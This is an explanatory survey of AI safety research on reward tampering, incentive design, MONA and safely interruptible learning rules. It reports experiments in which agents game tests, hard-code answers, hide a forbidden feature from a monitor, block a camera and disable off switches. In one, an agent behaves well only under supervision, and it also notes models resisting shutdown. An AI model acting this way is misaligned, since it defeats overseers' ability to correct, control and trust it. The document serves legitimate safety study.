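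The method grew out of work on copyright. Near access-freeness, the copyright guarantee of Vyas and colleagues, compares a model with a safe model that was not trained on the protected work. Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so they split the training data into two halves, with no protected work in both, and train a model on each half. For any given work, at least one of the two models was not trained on it and can serve as the safe model. The combined model gives each possible answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these to add up to 1. If the lower probabilities add up to 1/4, rescaling multiplies them by 4, so no answer is more than four times as likely as under the safe model.

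Splitting the data properly is difficult because other documents quote famous works. If both halves contain the lyrics of a song, neither model is safe for that song. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* also raises a legal objection. Copyright law protects the way an author expresses something but lets others reuse the underlying ideas and, in some circumstances, quote the text. A limit on how much any one work can influence a model may therefore rule out lawful uses.

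The guarantee may also allow unlawful copying. In 2025 the computer scientist Aloni Cohen showed that a near access-free model can still let users copy a work word for word. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so it weakens with repetition, as a quantilizer's does. If each answer can be up to 2¹⁰ times as likely as under the safe model, a user who requests a passage in 20 pieces can make the whole passage up to 2²⁰⁰ times as likely.

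## Incentives to tamper with reward, and training designs that remove them

A quantilizer pursues a flawed reward but can depart only so far from trusted behavior. Designers can also let an agent maximize freely and change the objective so that a harmful way of getting reward no longer works. To do that, they need to know, ideally before training, which parts of the world an objective gives an agent reason to influence.

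### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utility (the quantities it tries to maximize), and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the variable at the arrow's start can directly affect the one at its end. An arrow into a square means that the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's start before it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

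For the post recommender described earlier, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of gaining utility. Suppose a recommender gains utility from clicks. Angry posts make a user's opinions angrier, and the user then clicks on 60 of every 100. If the same posts didn't change the user's opinions, the user would click on only 30. Calm posts don't change opinions and get 40 clicks per 100. The recommender gets the most clicks by showing angry posts, and half of those clicks come from the change in opinions.

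Everitt and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define the incentive. U is the agent's utility when it decides optimally. U(X_d) is the utility it would get if the variable X took the value it would have had under another decision d, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes the expected value of U(X_d) differ from that of U, given what the agent knew when it decided. In the example, X is the user's opinions and d is showing calm posts. U is 60 and U(X_d) is 30, so the incentive exists.

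Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive to control every variable it would gain from controlling. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even with no means of doing so. In their example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision can't change who falls ill.

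Checking the definition directly requires numbers that designers rarely have, but Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram's arrows alone can rule out an incentive. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. "Admits" means at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive.

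The criterion is sound, meaning that no choice of parameters produces the incentive without such a path. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision would not change X. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X would not change the utility. In both cases, U(X_d) equals U.

The criterion is also complete, which means that whenever the path exists, some set of numbers produces the incentive. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the utility is the last copy. The agent chooses 1. Giving X the value it would have had under 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so the agent has an incentive on X. A stricter criterion that used only the arrows would therefore miss some incentives.

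A path in the diagram means only that an incentive is possible. A designer who wasn't sure whether posts affect users' opinions would still draw an arrow from posts to opinions, but if posts had no effect, the recommender would have no incentive to change those opinions. The arrows also can't show which of two incentives is stronger. A correct diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, which is the reverse of what a behavioral test can do.

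### Paying the recommender for predicted clicks

Two paths connect the recommender's decision to its utility:

- posts → clicks
- posts → changed opinions → clicks

The designers want to keep the direct path and remove the one through opinions. Everitt and colleagues do this by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original preferences to estimate whether that user would click on each post. Posts still change people's opinions, so that arrow stays in the diagram, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the utility. Posts now affect the utility only through predicted clicks. The user's original opinions do affect the predictions, but the recommender can't change what the user thought before seeing any posts.

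In the example, the model predicts 30 clicks for angry posts and 40 for calm ones, so the recommender shows calm posts. Its reward would still be 40 if the user's opinions changed, so it has no incentive to change them. As a result, the company loses a third of its real clicks, which fall from 60 to 40.

The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. If the developers trained it on people who had already read a week of angry posts, its predictions would include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on the clicks each post gets when the system offers that post alone.

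### Tampering with the reward function

Reward tampering means interfering with the scoring. The boat-racing program that circled for points didn't do this, because it exploited a badly chosen score that worked as written. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between changing the reward function and changing its inputs. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, a certain sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, so a capable agent could rewrite its own score. A self-driving car might instead change the inputs, by discovering how to use a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

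They illustrate the problem with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want a = 1 and b = −1, but the program starts with values that reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the values. The agent can also step on tiles that switch a and b between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both to 1 and collecting all the rocks and diamonds. The designers want actions to affect reward through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, but the diagram also has an unwanted path from actions to reward through the reward function.

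Current-reward-function optimization removes an agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function to get more reward. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the prediction with its current reward function, even for times after the function has changed. An agent at time k maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_k is the reward function at time k. An ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so it gains if a later function gives more reward for the same states.

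Suppose a and b already have the right values, and the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. An ordinary agent gets a reward of 1 for bringing in only the diamond, but 3 if it first switches b to 1 and then brings in everything. An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function scores the tampering plan at 1 − 2 = −1, so it leaves the tiles alone.

The drawback is that the agent's goals can change partway through a task. It might push rocks into the goal area, have its reward function corrected, and then remove the rocks to make room for diamonds. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to avoid correction, because its action can affect its later reward function, which affects its own later actions and therefore the outcomes that its current function scores. On the grid, such an agent walks around the user and gathers rocks. It no longer has an incentive to inflate its reward,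 but it has an incentive to keep its current reward function, including any mistakes in it.

Designers can remove that incentive too, by having the agent plan as if it would always follow its current reward function. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds. Some learning rules treat interruptions in a similar way. But the agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, and it doesn't prepare for a correction it could have foreseen. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let the user change it.

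Another approach is to treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. An agent on the grid that knows the user is trustworthy will then go to the user as soon as possible. It still has an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. The agent will also ignore any correction it considers uninformative. How well it judges this depends on assumptions the designers have to supply, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn from data how the corrections relate to it.

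### Tampering with the inputs

None of these changes would stop the car with the GPS bug, because its current reward function gives a false arrival the same reward as a real one. The car's action affects the receiver, which changes the receiver's reading and therefore the reward.

One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from raw sensor readings. If the car's model of the road is good enough to predict that the car is still miles from its destination, the false reading does not increase its reward. But the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and the sensors must sometimes reveal real progress, or nothing will make the beliefs track it. The agent could also tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. Designers can remove the incentive to do so much as they do for the reward function, by having the agent plan as if it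 would always use its current model.

The reward function could instead depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a function that rewards only following that policy would solve the problem. In practice, anyone able to write such a function could more easily program the policy directly and skip the training.

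### Objectives that leave out some effects

Predicted clicks and current-reward-function optimization both hold one variable fixed when the agent evaluates its plans. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say how it should be and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. Few people would trust a company to write a reward function for the right beliefs, so the aim is to give the agent no reason to influence those beliefs in any direction.

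A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. The designers first choose a default behavior and estimate how the delicate part would develop under it. They then score each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed that way. The default can come from a trusted policy or from a rule about how the delicate part usually changes, or the designers can freeze that part as it is.

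In an example from the paper, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water to get the 10. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as fixed, the agent takes the long route, because it scores the short one as if the person were still there and so gains nothing by pushing. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. It can respond to a change in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause one. An agent trained to help people out of rivers would be better still. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

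Experiments on the real system cannot determine these path-specific effects, except within a single step, because the reward depends on a combination that never occurs, in which the agent takes one action and the delicate part develops as it would have after another. Designers therefore need a simulation or extra assumptions, and their estimates may be wrong. Even inaccurate estimates remove the incentive as long as the value they use for the delicate part does not depend on the agent's action.

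### Training each step on approval

To use these methods, designers must name the part of the world they want to protect. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method that removes the incentive to influence anything after the current step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the reward that follows it. MONA trains an action only on its immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this score without seeing what happens after the action. The action still affects later events, but in the diagram for that action, no path leads from those events to the action's utility. By the graphical criterion, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or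 reward.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets undeserved reward through two or more steps that would not have been enough separately. An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it could gain by misleading the overseer about how good an action is.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In each, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could influence the training of earlier steps.

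In the first environment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. The researchers prompted it to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It scored well on its own tests and badly on separate, high-quality ones. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.

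In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers created the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

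The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although its summaries rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances favorably for Welsh applicants, whom the data favored, and doubtfully for English ones. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on an application, which greatly reduced the ordinary model's score and left the MONA model's unaffected. They also once mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor probably didn't cause the hiding. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

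The third environment was a four-by-four grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. According to data the team released, agents with ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time and completed the intended task 7.7% of the time. MONA agents never did it, and completed the intended task 99.9% of the time.

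### What MONA costs

MONA agents can learn only the long-term strategies that an overseer can recognize as good. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it. They intend MONA for later systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first.

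MONA agents can still do better than their overseers. If the approval score equals the future reward an expert would get after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert, and plays optimally if the expert does.

An agent can also do the task with a fairly inaccurate approval score if it plans a few steps ahead. On the Camera Dropbox grid, adding noise to the approval score made agents more likely to fail at the task, and planning further ahead made up for this. But agents that planned too far ahead learned to block the camera. When blocking it took more boxes, and so more steps, agents could safely plan further ahead. A developer usually won't know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes, and will have to guess cautiously.

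Looking further ahead doesn't always help an agent get reward. The researchers constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a harmful strategy because that step happens to look good. MONA removes the incentive to plan such a strategy, but no theorem guarantees that the agent will never carry one out.

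It also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. A model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, earning an undeserved reward immediately. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work. Developers would have to catch this some other way, or divide the work into steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

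In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval score came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, instead got the score from simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with a learned overseer. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the results come from a single run per setting. With longer training, the agent could become competent or learn to cheat.

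### When the diagram is missing an arrow

A proof that an incentive is absent depends on which arrows the designer left out of the causal diagram. MONA's theorem assumes that approval does not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested a case where it does. They gave each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model, had the copy make the decision, and used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to slant its summaries by nationality, because the copy responded to their tone. Training was as short-sighted as before, but the summary could now affect the approval through the copy's decision.

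A developer could add such an arrow by accident. Suppose an overseer who finds loan summaries hard to judge uses a prediction market to forecast how well each one will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

Current-reward-function optimization also relies on assumptions represented by missing arrows in the causal diagram. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate, because their cooperation then helps it even by the standards of its current function. Everitt and colleagues remark that assumptions like this would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling.

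Routine retraining could restore the recommender's incentive. Suppose the company retrains the prediction model every month on recent clicks and trains the recommender to maximize predicted clicks over a year. The posts the recommender shows in January change users' opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks used to retrain the model, which determines the recommender's reward in February.

Some arrows in a causal diagram are easy to check. For example, an inspector can tell whether a training program passes later rewards back to earlier steps by reading a small part of its code. Arrows that run through people or markets are much harder to rule out, because an experiment can miss a small or unusual effect.

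### Harm without an incentive

The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes side effects. Suppose the user in the earlier example would have clicked on 50 of every 100 angry posts even if their opinions had not changed. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks would then show angry posts instead of calm ones, because the predicted clicks are 50 per 100 posts rather than 40. The user would become just as angry as under the original design, even though the anger doesn't increase the recommender's reward.

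Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommendation service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

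Removing an incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. The authors compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many sources. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, though a single harmful accident can disprove it.

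### Trained models may not pursue the training objective

The theorems describe agents that make optimal decisions for a stated objective. A trained model did well on that objective in the situations it met during training, but it may have learned to pursue something else. Researchers call choosing a good training objective outer alignment, and matching the model's own aims to that objective inner alignment. Everitt and colleagues say that their work on reward tampering concerns only outer alignment. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" from other training might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Experiments that measure whether trained models seek reward address inner alignment.

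An agent can also behave well when its objective rewards tampering, since it may not be capable enough to tamper or may not have discovered how. In the programming experiment, the ordinary training objective rewarded trivial tests from the beginning. After 300 to 400 training steps, the model was making fewer obvious mistakes, and the main warning sign was that its tests were somewhat narrow. After about 500 steps, it was strongly reward hacking. A tester who examined the model at step 300 could easily have approved it without learning that the objective rewarded trivial tests.

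Conversely, an agent can tamper without an incentive, for example out of a habit from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues started one Camera Dropbox experiment with an agent that always blocked the camera, then trained it with MONA. The agent unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent takes to learn the task. If the developers had deployed it before those steps, it would have kept blocking the camera, even though the new objective gave it no reason to.

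## Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Operators sometimes have to interrupt an agent while it is still learning, and the interruptions can affect what it learns. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, so it should go outside. But it rains half the time, and staff carry the robot in whenever it rains. An interrupted trip earns nothing, so going outside is worth only 0.5 on average and the robot learns to stay in. The reward function was correct, but the robot learned the wrong behavior because it was trained as if the staff's interventions were part of the task. If it could disable its off switch, it would have an instrumental control incentive to do so.

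### Interruptions as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, not as an event in its environment. The designers specify which situations call for an interruption and what the agent does during one, such as stopping all movement. They also set a probability θ. When somebody presses the button, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise.

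Under the exact definition, an agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of interruptions, there is some θ that rises to 1 over time for which the agent's own policy becomes, in the limit, as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The robot should act as if staff will never carry it in again, however often they have done so before. MIRI describes this as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that help their operators correct them.

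### One term in the update

Q-learning and a similar rule called Sarsa both keep a table of values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward it will get after taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, gets reward r and arrives in state s′. Each rule then moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward a target:

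- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, and its table gives a value of 1 to carrying a box and 0 to shutting down. Q-learning uses the 1 whatever the weather. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which average 0.5. Sarsa is an on-policy method, so it learns the value of the behavior the agent actually follows, including any interruptions. Q-learning is off-policy and learns the value of the best behavior even while the agent is doing something else.

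Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two main states to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, so without interruptions the agent should always take a.

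Now suppose the agent is interrupted at least half the time in the second state. If it always tries to take a, the first reward is still 1. The second reward averages at most 0.5 and counts half, so it adds at most 0.25, and all the later rewards together add at most 0.5. The total is therefore less than 1.75. If the agent always takes b in the first state, it never enters the state where interruptions happen, and its total is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8.

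Sarsa learns to take b. Q-learning values a at 2 and b at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it keeps choosing a. It therefore doesn't learn to avoid its off switch, but it earns less than it would by avoiding the interruptions.

Sarsa can be fixed with a small change to its target, where a′ becomes an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. When staff shut the robot down in the rain, the update uses the value of carrying a box, because that is what the robot would have done. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe-Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible.

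### What the proofs assume

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa cover environments with bounded rewards and finitely many states, all reachable from one another. They also require the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often while choosing at random less and less. They describe the agent's behavior only in the limit, not after any finite number of steps.

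If staff always stopped the robot in a certain place, it could never learn what its other actions would do there, so θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. In one schedule that works, the chance of a random action and the chance of ignoring the button are both 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. On the 10,000th visit each is 1%, so the robot ignores the button and acts at random with a probability of one in 10,000. In a place where staff always press the button, the robot makes only about 14 uninterrupted random moves on average in the first million visits.

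A second schedule uses 1/log t at step t, so the agent would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps. Multiplying by a small constant would reduce that figure but slow learning. Few operators would want an emergency stop that deliberately ignores some presses. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that these slow schedules are meant for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ, the probability of obeying a press, could rise faster in practice.

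Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from the reason for an interruption. If staff stop the robot because it is about to hit somebody, and its reward doesn't penalize collisions, it will do the same thing next time.

### Why an untouched button proves little

If nobody interrupts them, Sarsa and Q-learning end up with the same policy, so a tester who never presses the button can't tell them apart. A tester who does press it may not see a difference for a long time. Suppose a Sarsa agent in the two-state example averages its targets over all its visits, and after 10,000 uninterrupted visits it values a at 2. Staff then start interrupting it half the time. The agent will switch to b when its value for a falls below 1.8. If the new targets average 1.75, that takes another 40,000 visits, and until then the agent prefers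 the same action as one trained with Q-learning.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports a similar delay. When the learning rate shrank with each visit, the agents were extremely slow to learn how much reward a permanent interruption would lose them, so Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid where an agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. One tile in the corridor stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the reward for an uninterrupted trip as 42 without the button and 38 with it. An interrupted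 trip earns −100, so the average reward without pressing the button is −29, and an agent that maximizes reward will press it.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents that use neural networks instead of tables. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, avoided this only after they changed its software to record the action that an interruption forced on the agent instead of the one the agent had proposed. Without that change, the records would show that walking toward the goal sometimes leaves the agent stuck, and the interruption would again look like part of the environment.

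An inspector can check both this detail and the term in the update by reading the code. Watching the agent is less informative, even if it presses the button. If the button were on the shortest route, a safely interruptible agent would press it too, because it has no reason to protect the off switch.

### Why on-policy learning is not the cause

How an agent responds to interruptions depends on the equation that its learning rule solves in the limit. Leike and colleagues explained their results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt showed that this difference does not predict the agent's response. Safe-Sarsa, which they generalize as Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

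They consider any situation where the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. This covers interruptions, safety filters, faulty motors, and supervisors who inspect the policy before letting it act. The equations behind Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do not include the modification, so an agent that solves them behaves as if its actions were never modified. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future modifications but not for a modification to the current action. A method that tries out whole policies and keeps those with the most reward, such as an evolution strategy, accounts for both.

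In one experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Honest work earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while cheating earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent could act in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3. The agent ended up in the setting it hadn't chosen 10% of the time, so an agent that chose reality and never cheated would average a reward of 1.8.

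| Learning rule | Behavior under the supervisor | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to cheat everywhere, and gets caught | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, cheats there, and behaves in the simulation | 2.7 | Yes | No |

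In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy produced an agent that passes the supervisor's behavioral test and then cheats, though it needed far more training data than the other methods. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable because its open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward function is wrong.

The last column shows a drawback of ignoring modifications. In another grid, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random and it has trouble reaching its goal. A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky because it estimates its future reward as if it would stay sober and act optimally. Designers can change this by recording the action the agent intended instead of the one it carried out, which makes the stumbling look like part of the environment. Designers therefore have to decide which modifications the agent should learn about.

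### Several agents, and an adversary

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can't brake when he needs to on a snowy road. This can happen even if each car uses a learning rule that is safely interruptible on its own.

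With several agents, learning may have no single best policy to converge to. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that interruptions neither affect what an agent learns from a given action in a given state nor prevent exploration. Q-learning meets these requirements if every agent can observe all the others' actions, but can fail to if each observes only its own. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if their choices match. The second currently prefers 1 and chooses at random 10% of the time, so the first gets the reward 5% of the time when it plays 0. If staff then force the second agent to play 1 in 90% of rounds, that rate falls to 0.5%, and the first agent can't observe the cause.

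The remedy is to signal to every agent when any of them is interrupted, and to leave those steps out of training. This works only if the interruptions don't depend on how the step turned out. If staff removed every step that ended in a certain state, the agents would learn that the state is unreachable.

*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) adds an adversary who can falsify what the agent perceives. False traffic reports could lead a predictable self-driving car down a forest road into an ambush, possibly somewhere its operator can't interrupt it. The paper suggests that the agent should always choose some actions at random, excluding dangerous ones such as driving off the road. This makes the agent harder to trap, but it follows the best policy less often. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa can both be adapted to work this way.

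### Language models and policy gradients

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. These methods include policy gradients, which developers now use to train language models. Policy gradients adjust action probabilities directly. The standard formula, set out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), pushes each action's log-probability in proportion to the total reward that followed the action.

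*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) works out what happens when a fixed outside policy overrides some of the actions. The overridden steps drop out of the calculation, and the remaining steps are treated as usual. But the reward after an interruption still counts toward the actions taken before it. When staff shut the warehouse robot down, it learns nothing from the shutdown step, but its earlier decision to go outside gets a reward of 0. Over many days, going outside earns an average reward of 0.5, so the robot again learns to stay indoors. Leike and colleagues likewise say that policy gradients are not safely interruptible without modification.

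Developers could discard every interrupted run, but the effect depends on the learning method. In the simplest version, a run with a reward of 0 doesn't change the policy, so discarding it makes no difference and the robot still stays indoors. Many programs first subtract the average reward to reduce noise. If they average only the runs they keep, discarding a run has the same effect as giving it an average reward, and this robot learns to go outside. However, people often stop a software agent because it is doing something wrong, and discarding those runs would keep the bad results out of training. El Mhamdi and colleagues found the same problem with removing steps selectively.

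Turning off learning while the button is pressed may not help either. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that if an interruption ends the trial early, the agent collects less reward. The agent can then learn that locking a door makes trials longer, even if it doesn't know the button exists. The paper proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it appears to keep earning reward.

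There is still no full theory of how policy gradients respond to modified actions. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to carry out the actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning ignored this and averaged −0.46, while an evolution strategy exploited it and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE did neither and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation to future work.

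The exploration assumption is also hard to meet, because a language model can write far too many different texts to try them all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on tasks that sometimes required switching away from a familiar action. When switching was rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning did not discover it and made it even rarer. A language model might therefore leave its off switch alone only because it has never tried anything else, even if its training would reward it for disabling the off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some experiments, but argues that this is weak evidence about how they would behave in a catastrophe.

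Recent work often uses "interruptible" to mean that an agent copes well with an interruption, a property developers can test directly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that web-browsing agents often carry on with outdated assumptions after a user changes a request. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) found that drones were more likely to crash after an operator took over and then handed back control, and that the interruption degraded the information in their memory. A learning rule that ignores interruptions wouldn't necessarily prevent either problem.

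*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the word for a property of the whole system, in which operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions and the agent cannot tamper with the controls. It recommends putting those controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. Such controls can work with any learning rule, but if training lowers the agent's reward whenever somebody uses them, the agent still gains from finding a way around them.

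## Experiments that test what a trained model is after

An inspector who reads a training program can often work out what it rewards, but not whether the resulting model has learned to pursue that reward. Suppose one chatbot answers honestly because its developers want honesty, and another does so because honest answers score well. They give the same answers as long as the scoring favors honesty.

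To find out whether a waiter is friendly for the sake of tips, you could tell him that customers can no longer tip and watch how he treats the next table. Experiments on AI models follow the same logic. The experimenter changes one thing, such as what the model has learned about how it is scored, keeps the task the same, and sees whether the behavior changes. (If the waiter stays friendly, he may simply not have believed you.)

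### A unit test for hidden incentives

In 2020 David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike published an early test of this kind, for training methods rather than individual models. They were worried about systems that raise their scores by changing the data they will later receive, such as a recommender that makes its users easier to predict. They designed a test for this incentive modeled on unit tests, which programmers use to check one small piece of a program at a time.

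In the test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two moves modeled on the prisoner's dilemma. For example, cooperating might lower the current reward by 1 point and raise the next one by 2. The designers set the training method to count only the immediate reward, so the agent should never cooperate. If it does, it has learned to improve its own future situation, which the stated objective does not reward.

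Q-learning sometimes failed the test, and so did population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. A learner that always cooperates earns 1 point a round and one that never does earns 0, so the copying favors cooperators, even though each learner trains only on its immediate reward. In a simulated recommendation service, Krueger and colleagues also found that strong learners in population-based training improved their scores by changing their users.

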